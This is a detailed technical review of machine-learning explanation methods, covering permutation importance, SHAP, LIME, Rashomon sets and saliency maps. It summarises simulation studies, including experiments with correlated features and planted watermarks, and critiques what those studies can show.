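Besides LOCO, Hooker and Mentch recommend shuffling a feature and then training a new model on the shuffled data. With either method, the new model makes predictions only for realistic cases. In their ten-feature simulation, these methods and a conditional shuffle gave about the same ranking for forests, neural networks and linear models.

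This method requires an extra model for every feature. It also ranks the correlated pair lower than expected from its coefficients, for the same reason that LOCO gave the duplicated income columns scores of zero.

Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bike rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high by ordinary permutation importance but low when they shuffled it and retrained the model. They point out that an analyst who kept only the top features might have kept temperature instead of the year and made later predictions worse.

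### Three alternatives from 2026

Borgonovo and colleagues propose three ways to avoid extrapolation without refitting the prediction model. The first converts every feature to a normal distribution, predicts each feature from the others, shuffles only the prediction errors, and converts the result back to the original scale. The second replaces the shuffled values with knockoffs, artificial features that imitate the correlations among the real ones. The third moves a feature's value only to the ends of a narrow interval around it and records how much the prediction changes.

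They tested these on the ten-feature simulation from Hooker and Mentch. If shuffling preserves the correlation, the correct permutation importance of each correlated feature is about 0.033, compared with 0.167 when all features are independent. (In their table, the correct values for the other eight features are about 5 percent higher than in the independent case, which cannot be right, since nothing about those features changed.) The first two methods came close to the correct values for linear models and neural networks but varied more for forests.

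One of the interval method's two versions produced a ranking far from the correct one. The other gave the correlated pair the same importance as independent features with equal coefficients, which would suit an analyst who wants to recover the coefficients. Both versions depend on the choice of intervals.

The researchers fitted a linear regression that included products of pairs of features to a well-known dataset of Boston house values. Shuffling one feature, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of the house values is only 84, so predicting the average for every house would have produced a much smaller error. The result also shows that the exemption for linear models is narrow, because a product of two features can become very large when shuffling combines values that never occur together.

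Restricting the shuffle lowered this score to 0.72 with the first method and to 54 with knockoffs. Both methods are meant to estimate the same quantity, so an analyst faced with this 75-fold difference would not know which to believe. Their theoretical guarantees assume that the features are jointly normal after each is transformed to a normal scale. If two features are instead the sine and cosine of the same random angle, neither helps predict the other's average value. The prediction errors are then the original values, and shuffling them creates the same impossible cases as before.

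### Testing for extrapolation first

Since every remedy has drawbacks, an analyst may want to know whether the ordinary scores are good enough. In *TRIP*, Foote and Krizanc (2025) propose a test for random forests. After shuffling a feature, they measure how far each altered case lies from the training cases that share its final group in each tree. They do the same for a column of random numbers added before training, since shuffling that column cannot create unrealistic combinations. If the distances are clearly larger for the real feature, the forest is probably extrapolating.

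In a simulation with eight features, two of them correlated at 0.75, the test gave p-values of about 0.0001 for the pair and typically above 0.5 for the others. It also flagged a sine and cosine pair, which checking correlations would have missed. In another simulation, six of the eight features formed two correlated groups of three. Ordinary permutation importance ranked the two independent features last, while conditional importance ranked them first, and the test correctly flagged the other six.

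The test takes little computation but doesn't correct the importance scores, so an analyst who gets a warning still has to spend the computing time on one of the other methods. Foote and Krizanc also treated conditional importance as the truth to evaluate the test, so their results are only as good as that score. With many features, the test stops working because all distances become similar. They work around this by first compressing the features into a few combinations. For a prostate cancer dataset, they reduced 630 genes to seven combinations, but the resulting scores describe groups of genes rather than single genes.

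### When the noise features rank highest

Changing the shuffle cannot help if the trees tend to split on the wrong features. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (Fröhlich, Durst and Behr, 2025) simulates an outcome equal to $X_1+X_2$ plus noise, along with three features that have no effect on it. $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of 0.5, and every other pair of features has a correlation of 0.8. Averaged over 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 cases each, the three features with no effect had higher impurity importance than $X_1$ and $X_2$.

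All the features have a variance of 1, so the covariances with the outcome explain the result:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_1,Y)=1+0.5=1.5,\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(X_3,Y)=0.8+0.8=1.6$$

On its own, the noise feature $X_3$ predicts the outcome better than either real feature, because it carries information about both. A tree that evaluates one feature at a time therefore favors $X_3$ at the first split, even with unlimited data. When the researchers raised the correlation between the real features to 0.8, the covariance of $X_1$ with the outcome rose to 1.8 and the real features ranked first again.

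Their remedy intervenes during training. Before the tree evaluates a split on a feature, the method gives each case the weight

$$w=\frac{P(x_j)}{P(x_j\mid x_{-j})}$$

so that unusual combinations count for more. A low earner with a high credit limit gets a large weight, and a low earner with a low limit gets a small one. In the weighted data, the feature is no longer correlated with the others, and a noise feature loses its borrowed association with the outcome.

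Putting large weights on a few cases reduces the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. If 10 out of 100 borrowers have a weight of 9 and the rest have a weight of 1, it is only 36. Fröhlich and colleagues let the analyst set a minimum for this number. In their simulations, a lower minimum made the scores much better at separating real features from noise, but made predictions slightly less accurate. The probabilities in the weights are also unknown in practice, so the analyst needs further models to estimate them. And because the weighting produces a new forest, its scores cannot be used to explain the decisions of a forest that the bank already uses.

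## Simulations of SHAP and LIME with correlated features

SHAP and LIME also run the model on artificial records, and their standard versions fill in or vary each feature without regard to the others. Correlated features can therefore cause the same problem as in permutation importance. Cickovic and Serafino measured the effect in *Explainability in machine learning* (June 2026), using simulated data with correlations like those in many credit and economic datasets. Both work in the Bank of England's Model Review and Development Division, and they published the results on the Bank's staff blog as their own views, not the Bank's.

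### Fifty features with known coefficients

They generated two datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features each, one with independent features and one with correlated features. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. Most correlations in the second dataset were weak, with a median absolute value of about 0.20. On each dataset they fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model (a series of small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones) and a neural network. They ranked the features by SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. They repeated the whole procedure 500 times.

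The benchmark was the ranking implied by the true coefficients. Cickovic and Serafino used Spearman's rank correlation to measure agreement with it. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. In a list of ten features, a value of 0.5 means features are typically about three places from their benchmark positions.

Agreement on the top ten features was close to 1 when the features were independent. When they were correlated, median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative agreement. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while features with little or no effect moved up.

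The simulations are good evidence against using one model's scores to rank the influences on an outcome. They are weaker evidence about whether the scores describe the model, because the benchmark comes from the data and not from the fitted models. For instance, loan amount and monthly repayment are correlated. If only the loan amount affects default but a random forest often splits on the monthly repayment, a score that gives the repayment credit describes the forest correctly but counts as an error under the simulation's benchmark. Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods make it harder to identify what drives a model's behaviour, but their comparison cannot establish this.

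In the linear regression, the formulas for SHAP values and permutation importance contain the fitted coefficients but not the correlations between features. If all the features have the same variance, both methods rank them by the size of the fitted coefficients, so any disagreement with the true ranking comes from the fit. Cickovic and Serafino do not report how closely each model matched the true coefficients, which would have helped separate errors in the models from errors in the scores.

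They suggest sorting correlated features into groups, such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, and reporting importance for each group. They consider conditional SHAP too computationally demanding and too fragile for routine use with many features.

### Direction and strength

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) found that the data-level reading was common in business research and tested it. They simulated 81 datasets, each with 5,000 cases and a yes-or-no outcome. The datasets had 10, 20 or 30 features, and the true formula included 0, 5 or 10 squared terms and 0, 5 or 10 products of two features. One pair of features had a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 1. For each dataset, the researchers searched over several kinds of model and explained the most accurate one.

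Their measure of strength alignment compares two rankings of the features by average absolute SHAP value, one from the fitted model and one from the true formula $G$. They do the same for LIME. A model identical to $G$ would score 1, apart from sampling noise, so the measure shows how far the fitted model's use of the features differs from that of $G$. It does not penalise SHAP for measuring something other than coefficients.

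Direction alignment concerns what happens when feature $j$ changes by an amount $\delta$ and the others stay fixed. It is the share of such changes for which

$$\operatorname{sign}\big(\phi_j(x^{+\delta})-\phi_j(x)\big)=\operatorname{sign}\big(G(x^{+\delta})-G(x)\big)$$

where $x^{+\delta}$ is the case after the change. (When the true change is negligible, the score must barely change either.) For LIME, the left side uses the coefficient times $\delta$. Looking at how the SHAP value changes, and not at its sign, avoids the flaw in the decision rule that Bilodeau and colleagues tested.

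Even with a perfect model, SHAP values can fail the direction test when features interact. For example, if the outcome is $G=x_1+x_1x_2$ and the features are independent with mean zero, the SHAP value of $x_1$ is $x_1+x_1x_2/2$, because SHAP splits the product term equally between the two features. At $x_2=-1.5$, raising $x_1$ by 1 lowers the outcome by 0.5 but raises the SHAP value by 0.25.

Average alignment was high for both methods, and SHAP did better than LIME, but the results varied widely between datasets. In the worst cases, SHAP's strength alignment fell to about 0.5, and so did LIME's direction alignment, which is no better than chance.

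How much the bad cases matter depends on how often they occur in practice. Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* argues that misleading results in particular scenarios do not show that a method does more harm than good, and that answering that question would require a representative sample of real applications. The 81 simulated datasets are not such a sample. But a researcher usually has only one dataset and doesn't know the true formula, so they can't tell from a high average whether their dataset is one of the bad cases.

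Wang and colleagues identify correlation as the main property of the data that reduces alignment. This finding is hard to generalise because each dataset had only one pair of correlated features. In a third of the datasets, the two features were exact copies, so no method could recover their separate effects, which may explain some of the worst results.

On each dataset, the researchers also trained models with accuracies from 70 to 90 percent. Each 5-point increase in accuracy was associated with an average rise of 0.10 in SHAP's direction alignment. They conclude that high accuracy is necessary for alignment but not sufficient.

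The word "necessary" needs a qualification, because accuracy also depends on noise in the outcome. In the paper's introductory example, a model of app downloads reached only 72 percent accuracy, which the researchers attribute largely to noise they had added. Even a model with the right coefficients would score poorly on such data. A model should therefore be judged by how close it comes to the best achievable accuracy. The noise in the 81 datasets was small, so judging those models by accuracy alone was nearly equivalent.

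### Equally accurate models

To show that accuracy is not sufficient, Wang and colleagues took the ten best models for each dataset, whose accuracies were within 3 percentage points of one another, and ranked each model's features by SHAP. A feature's highest and lowest ranks differed on average by about 10 percent of the number of features, but some differed far more. In one dataset, a feature ranked first of 20 in one model and eleventh in another.

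The ten models belong to a Rashomon set, which takes its name from Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Fisher and colleagues define the set relative to a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)=\big\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\ \mathbb{E}L(f)\le\mathbb{E}L(f_{\text{ref}})+\varepsilon\big\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models under consideration, such as all linear models.

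A simple case shows why correlation makes these models disagree. Let the outcome be $x_1+x_2$ plus noise, where both features and the noise have variance 1. The best linear model has coefficients 1 and 1 and a squared error of 1. If the features have correlation $r$, a model with coefficients $1+t$ and $1-t$ has an error of

$$1+2(1-r)\,t^2$$

With $r=0.9$ and $t=0.5$, the error is 1.05. The models $1.5x_1+0.5x_2$ and $0.5x_1+1.5x_2$ are therefore both within 5 percent of the best error, but rank the features in opposite orders. If the features were independent, the same change in the coefficients would raise the error by 50 percent.

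Fisher and colleagues' range from the lowest to the highest reliance within the set, which they call model class reliance, makes this ambiguity visible. With their ratio of shuffled to intact loss and a tolerance of 0.05, the example gives the following ranges for $x_1$:

| Correlation between features | Best model's reliance | Lowest reliance | Highest reliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
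| 0.9 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 5.1 |

Reporting only the best model's reliance would give the same number in both rows. The range shows that, under strong correlation, the data leave the importance of $x_1$ largely undetermined. Its lowest value is still well above 1, so every accurate linear model uses $x_1$. If the range reached down to 1, at least one accurate model would not use it.

The answer depends on the analyst's choice of tolerance and model class. Finding the extreme scores also requires solving an optimisation problem over the whole class. Fisher and colleagues solved it for linear models and a type of kernel regression, but left neural networks as an open problem. Training ten networks and comparing their scores is easier, but it can miss the extremes.

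They also define a version that uses the conditional shuffle. With correlated features, the resulting range is generally closer to 1.

Comparing a few models can still warn of poor strength alignment. Wang and colleagues calculated how well the SHAP rankings of the ten models agreed within each dataset. Across datasets, this agreement had a correlation of 0.79 with strength alignment, and the equivalent correlation for LIME was 0.70. Agreement between the models' predictions had almost no correlation with strength alignment (0.09 for SHAP and 0.02 for LIME). Agreement in scores was much less informative about direction, with correlations of 0.33 for SHAP and 0.22 for LIME.

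This agreement is a practical measure because an analyst can calculate it without knowing the true formula. But it does not guarantee that the scores are correct, since all ten models may rely on the same suppressor variable, which would then get the same high score in each.

### Averaging the models before explaining them

An analyst with ten good models could average their importance scores, or average their predictions and explain the combined model. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) argues for the second approach when the aim is to learn about the data.

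Their argument separates two sources of error. One is excess risk, the amount by which a model's expected loss exceeds that of the best possible model. The other comes from measuring the loss on a limited number of test cases. For LOCO, the estimated score $\hat\psi_j$ differs from the true score $\psi_j$ by

$$\hat\psi_j-\psi_j=\mathcal{E}_{-j}-\mathcal{E}+O_P(n^{-1/2})$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the excess risk of the full model and $\mathcal{E}_{-j}$ that of the model refitted without feature $j$. The last term is the measurement error, which shrinks with the square root of the sample size $n$. Earlier theory assumed that excess risk shrinks faster than this. Paillard and colleagues consider the assumption unrealistic for neural networks and random forests with many features, in which case the models themselves cause most of the error.

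Suppose the best possible loss is 1 with income and 3 without it, so the true LOCO score of income is 2. One model predicts 1 too high for everyone, and another predicts 1 too low. Each has a loss of 2, so income scores 1 in both if the model refitted without income reaches the best possible loss of 3. Averaging the two scores still gives 1, but averaging the predictions cancels the errors and gives the correct score of 2.

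Real models share some of their errors, so the gain is smaller. In the paper's formula, explaining the average of $B$ models multiplies the error in LOCO by

$$\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{B}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the models' outputs. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 would cut the error to 55 percent. The proof leaves out the systematic error that all the models share, however, so the formula holds only if this error is equally large with and without the feature. Improvement is not guaranteed in every case either. If the full and refitted models both have an excess risk of 0.3, the two errors cancel. Reducing them to 0.1 and 0.2 would make the predictions better and the LOCO score worse.

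Simulations by Paillard and colleagues suggest that such cases are not typical. The simulations used three standard test functions with 20 features and 100 random repetitions. Explaining the combined model gave more accurate LOCO scores than averaging scores did, and separated relevant features from irrelevant ones more reliably. Averaging could reduce the scores' variation more but left a larger systematic error. The results were similar for SAGE, a Shapley-based score that divides a model's accuracy among the features.

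Other scores benefited less. Permutation importance hardly improved, even though the combined models predicted much better. This method uses the same model before and after shuffling a feature, so much of the model's error cancels. For Integrated Gradients, the two approaches give identical results because the score of an averaged model equals the average of the individual models' scores.

The same is true of a single applicant's SHAP values, as long as the method for filling in hidden features doesn't change. Taking absolute values breaks the equality. If debt contributes +2 points in one model and −2 in another, its contribution in the combined model is 0, but Caraker and colleagues' method, DASH, averages the absolute values and gives 2.

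Paillard and colleagues also predicted body mass index from blood proteins for 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Ten models combined explained 62 percent of the variation, while the individual models explained 54 percent on average. Explaining the combined model gave clearer importance to two proteins with known links to insulin and fat mass, whereas the error bars of the averaged scores largely overlapped zero. This is plausible support, although nobody knows the correct scores.

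A firmer check used a breast cancer dataset with ten genes that earlier research had linked to cancer subtypes and 40 others whose values the researchers had shuffled across patients. Ranking genes by the combined model's LOCO scores found the ten known genes sooner. But shuffling also removed the 40 genes' correlations with the known ones, which made the task easier than finding important genes among correlated ones.

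### Sampling noise in SHAP values

SHAP software can return different values each time it runs, even for the same model and applicant. Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating every subset of the features, so Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, uses a sample of subsets when there are many features. It fills in the features left out of each subset with values from a sample of other cases, called the background.

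*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an applicant whom a model rejects with high confidence. The three top features are her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, but her savings, checking account and credit history in another.

The researchers explained each case five times, with a new background of 100 rows each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the top feature for a neural network differed in 42.9 percent of the comparisons. The network's ten features have only 1,024 subsets, few enough for the software to evaluate them all, so the differences probably came from the choice of background rows. Choosing more representative rows reduced the figure to 32.0 percent. The scores were far more stable on two smaller datasets, where each case's usual top feature ranked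 first in about 96 to 97 percent of runs.

Small errors in the values can cause large changes in the ranking. Suppose two features have true SHAP values of 0.050 and 0.045, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01. Two runs would rank the features in different orders 46 percent of the time. Using 1,600 background rows instead of 100 would cut the standard deviation to a quarter and reduce that figure to about 14 percent. The sensitivity of rankings to small errors also explains why Hwang and colleagues found almost no instability when they measured the distance between the values instead of comparing the rankings.

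Sampling subsets also adds noise. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) describes three runs on the same case with identical settings that selected different sets of four features, and attributes this mainly to the random choice of subsets. According to *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020), this error is mostly random variation, which shrinks with more subsets. Sampling subsets in pairs reduces it further, and in tests the remaining error was close to zero after 256 samples.

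Retraining the model can change the scores much more than either kind of sampling. Caraker and colleagues examined all 435 pairs among 30 features. Sampling noise made the order of 11 percent of the pairs unstable with 50 background rows, and 4 percent with 200. Across 20 trained neural networks, the order of 87 percent was unstable. Hwang and colleagues also found that retraining usually had the larger effect on small datasets, but sampling had the larger effect on their two large ones. This is probably because models trained on more data resemble one another more closely, while a background of 100 rows remains just as noisy.

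Summarising the background data as a few cluster averages makes the scores more repeatable but changes what they estimate. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, Hwang and colleagues compared the top three features from each reduced background with those from the full background. The disagreement exceeded their threshold in 89 percent of comparisons when the reduced background consisted of cluster averages, but in only 6 percent when it consisted of random rows.

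*Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) similarly separates errors caused by limited data from errors caused by wrong assumptions. When two equivalent models get different SHAP values, as happened with the duplicated income columns, the paper attributes the difference to the assumption that features are independent. More sampling will not remove this difference.

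Simulations by Wang and colleagues support the same conclusion. Increasing the background data from 500 to 2,000 rows did not significantly change SHAP's alignment with the true formula.

### LIME's neighbourhood

LIME also samples at random, and the user must decide how large a neighbourhood to explain. A width $\nu$ controls the weight of each artificial variant $z$ of the case $x$:

$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{d(x,z)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

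where $d$ is the distance between them. A smaller width should make the explanation more local, but it can also leave almost nothing to fit. With ten features and variants drawn with variance 1 in each, the squared distance averages 10. The weight of such a variant is about 0.29 at a width of 2, and $e^{-500}$ at a width of 0.1. LIME's regression normally includes a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero, and with such tiny weights the penalty decides the result.

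*s-LIME* (Gaudel et al., 2022) compares three settings of LIME's width on a dataset of wines. The three settings gave different explanations of the same wine. At a width of 0.1 (the default is 0.75), every coefficient was zero.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows mathematically that the neighbourhood width can reverse a coefficient's sign. This could happen if predicted risk falls with age near the applicant's age but rises with age overall. The paper recommends large widths, which avoid the vanishing coefficients and the erratic behaviour at intermediate widths. But *OptiLIME* (2020) finds that a wider neighbourhood makes explanations more stable but less accurate in describing the model near the case.

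*Regional Explanations* (2026) applied LIME to a random forest trained on German credit data, with 1,000 cases and 20 features, and found that a slight change in the width could alter the coefficients considerably. In a simulated model, LIME also assigned importance to a feature that the model did not use in the region around the case.

Wang and colleagues raised LIME's width and number of variants to an extreme 10,000 each. At that width, all the variants have nearly equal weight, so the explanation is no longer local in any useful sense. LIME's rankings moved closer to the truth, but its directions became less accurate. According to the paper's appendix, averaging over several random seeds had the same mixed effect, although the main text reports that it improved both rankings and directions.

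## Experiments on networks with planted features

In the simulations of SHAP and LIME, the researchers knew the formula behind the data but not what the fitted models had learned from it. Experiments on image classifiers can give researchers more control over what a model has learned. Experimenters either replace a network's weights with random numbers, which destroys what it has learned, or plant a feature in the training images that the network needs for accurate predictions. They then check whether the saliency map, a picture showing the importance score of every pixel, changes accordingly.

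### Randomising weights and labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests. In the weight test, they randomised a trained network one layer at a time, from output to input, and recomputed the saliency map after each step. In the label test, they trained a second network on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images but does no better than chance on new ones. If a map reflects what a network learned, it should change a great deal in both tests.

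The plain gradient passed, and so did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative signals as they travel back through the network, failed. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps together, also failed. On a network trained to recognise objects in ImageNet photos, these two methods produced nearly the same maps even when every weight was random, so their maps depended little on what the network had learned.

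The maps that failed looked like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance using a network with a single layer of one small random filter. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which copies of the filter are active around it. In a uniform patch of sky, all the copies are in the same state, so the gradient is constant. At the edge of a wing, the pattern of active copies changes, so the edge appears in the map even though the filter is random.

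The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had reported that random and trained networks gave similar explanations. In a reply, *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the similarity for Integrated Gradients to a comparison that ignored the signs of the scores and included pixels that were certain to score zero.

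About 80 percent of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black. With a black baseline, these pixels score zero whatever the network does. If two maps share those zeros and have unrelated positive scores everywhere else, their rank correlation is still about 0.98. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between the trained and randomised networks settled near 0.4. It stayed above zero because Integrated Gradients multiplies an average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so bright pixels tend to get large scores even when the gradients are random. When they restored the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to zero.

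In their later paper, Adebayo and colleagues report both comparisons and confirm that the signs change. They add that the outline of a bird remained visible in the map after they randomised several blocks of the network. The scores from Integrated Gradients therefore depend on the weights, but someone looking at the map might not notice.

### What the randomisation tests can settle

A map can also stay the same because the trained and random networks respond to the same part of the image. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map for either network might highlight it. They built tasks in which the correct map for the trained network should differ from the one for the random network. In one, each image contained two photos side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso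 determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photos for the random one.

Yona and Greenfeld present example maps rather than measurements, but these are enough to show that Guided Backpropagation can depend on the network's weights. This finding doesn't make the method much more useful for an ordinary photo of one centred object, because the map still can't show whether the network has learned anything.

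In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to ranking methods by the test. Several of them helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. Maps from LRP and Guided Backpropagation changed less under randomisation than maps from gradient methods. But when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring regions of each map, the prediction fell further with those two methods than with the gradient methods.

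One reason is that random noise does extremely well in the test. A common measure of similarity between maps $A$ and $B$ contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If a method just printed random pixels, the covariance would be about zero and its maps would look ideally sensitive to the weights. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so they get some of this advantage.

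The other reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves part of the network's behaviour unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the grass in a photo, no change above them can make the output depend on the grass. Strongly active units also tend to stay influential. Suppose every unit in one group is at least ten times as active as any unit in another group of the same size. When random weights give the more active group a positive total contribution, the less active group matches it at most about 3 percent of the time. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its structure after the upper layers are randomised.

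Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map, but not which of two passing methods is better. Their argument about intact lower layers does not apply to a map that stays the same after every layer is randomised.

The test remains in use. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods that leave gradients unmodified responded to random weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to networks that locate objects. Researchers also use random networks as a control for sparse autoencoders, a tool for searching for features inside language models. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) treats low similarity after randomisation as a sign that its maps highlight what the model actually uses. That inference is too strong, because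 noise would also produce low similarity.

### Features that an accurate network must use

Planting a feature allows a more demanding test, because the experimenter knows where the importance should be. But a network may not rely on a planted feature just because it matches the label. One earlier experiment gave dogs and birds different backgrounds and assumed that the network relied on the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on those images and found that it could classify them accurately from either the animal or the background alone.

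They avoided the problem by making the original image content useless for predicting the label. They collected photos of easily confused bird species, kept each label with probability $r$, and flipped it otherwise. A network that relies only on the birds then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r,1-r)$, which is 50 percent when $r=0.5$. They then altered part of every image with a positive label by adding a watermark or noise, blurring it, or changing its brightness or hue. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95 percent accuracy, which they could do only by detecting the alteration.

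Nearly all the importance should then fall on the altered region. For images without the alteration, the same region still counts as correct, because the network can use the absence of a watermark as evidence. None of the five methods tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, GradCAM, LIME and SHAP) met this standard consistently. SHAP did best, placing 69 percent of the importance on regions that covered 40 percent of the image on average, compared with the 40 percent that random scores would have placed there.

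The standard may be slightly too strict for some alterations. A network might detect a brightened patch by comparing it with its surroundings, and it would then be using pixels outside the patch as suppressor variables. It is less likely to use surrounding pixels this way to detect a watermark with text.

The researchers also tested attention weights, which a text network uses to combine information from different words. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network's accuracy was above 97 percent, but the articles received only 8.6 percent of the attention, barely more than their 7.9 percent share of the words. This is probably because an earlier layer had already mixed information between neighbouring words, so the attention given to "beer" could carry information about the article before it.

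Rationale models, which select some words and classify the review from those alone, did much better and found nearly all the articles. When the researchers added articles that were unrelated to the label, the models selected some of those too.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers test an attribution method on a network that must use a known feature before they rely on the method for their real network. This is sensible, but SHAP was better at finding watermarks when they were more visible, and a method that merely highlighted conspicuous objects would pass a dry run with a conspicuous watermark. To rule this out, developers also need to test the method on a second network, whose images contain the same watermark but where it doesn't help predict the labels.

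### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran this comparison with 4,800 images of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, a pale, translucent logo with text appeared on 80 percent of the dog images and 20 percent of the cat images. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each, and the third version had no logos. For each version, they trained networks on five random splits of the data, with five random starting points per split.

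The experiments measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog image a higher dog score than a random cat image. Random guessing would produce an AUROC of 50 percent.

| Network trained on | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Test images without watermarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confounded images | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced images | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
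| Images without watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The first row shows that the confounded networks used the watermark. They did best when the watermark was a clue to the label and lost more than 13 points when it appeared equally often on cats and dogs. The balanced networks performed about equally well on all three test sets.

The researchers then took every test image with and without the watermark and computed five kinds of map: Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based approximation of SHAP), two variants of LRP called ε and αβ, and Deconvolution, a relative of Guided Backpropagation. They summarised each map by the relative importance of the watermarked area,

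$$\mathrm{RIW}=\frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i\in W}|a_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}|a_i|}$$

where $a_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, averaged over the colour channels after taking absolute values, $W$ is the set of watermark pixels and $D$ is the number of pixels in the image. A value of 2 means that a watermark pixel gets twice the importance of an average pixel.

The table gives the average for cat images with the watermark. The last two columns show how much of the variation in RIW across cats and dogs is explained by whether the test image has the watermark and by the watermark's role in training (confounded or balanced).

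| Method | Confounded networks | Balanced networks | Networks trained without watermarks | Explained by presence | Explained by role in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 63% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 67% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 54% | 3% |

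Without the watermark, the same area scored close to 1 in most cases. Adding the watermark raised the area's score for every network and method, and the scores were highest for the networks trained without watermarks. Between those networks and the balanced ones, the difference in training data explained 10 to 33 percent of the variation in scores, but the difference in scores was in the wrong direction for anyone using the maps to find shortcuts. The results were similar when the watermark's position varied from image to image.

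The figures of 2 and 3 percent somewhat understate the effect of training because they pool images with and without the watermark, and the large difference between those two groups makes any other effect look small. For watermarked cats alone, the published means and standard errors imply that the watermark's role in training explains about 11 percent of the variation for Integrated Gradients and 19 percent for LRP-αβ. But an engineer normally has only one network, with no balanced counterpart to compare it with. She could not conclude from a score of 1.89 that the network relies on the watermark, because networks that gain nothing from it typically score 1.72.

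### The edge filter and the lightness study

Clark and colleagues compared the maps with a Laplace filter, which adds up a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel. The filter uses no network, but its output looked much like the attribution maps and gave the watermark on cat images a relative importance of 1.79. The brightness of the raw image gave 1.40.

To separate edges from brightness, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding so that dark pixels had high values and light pixels low ones. New networks trained on these images were about as accurate as the earlier ones. Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark's area lower scores when the watermark was present, as did Integrated Gradients in the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the area higher scores when the watermark was present. Clark and colleagues infer that scores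 from the first three methods depend mainly on pixel values, while those from the other two depend mainly on edges.

A second study changed the lightness of whole images, using 15,000 photos of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In the confounded version, the researchers darkened half the animals and brightened half the vehicles. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. Networks trained on the confounded version relied heavily on lightness. Their AUROC was 96.8 on confounded images and 64.3 on balanced ones.

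Each image had separate channels for hue, lightness and saturation, so the researchers could measure the share of importance each method gave to lightness. For every method except Deconvolution, this share rose in brightened images and fell in darkened ones, whether or not the network had learned to use lightness as a clue. A method that detected the use of lightness should have given it more importance in both kinds of image, since darkness was as strong a clue as brightness. Deconvolution did this, but only slightly and only for networks that had learned to use lightness.

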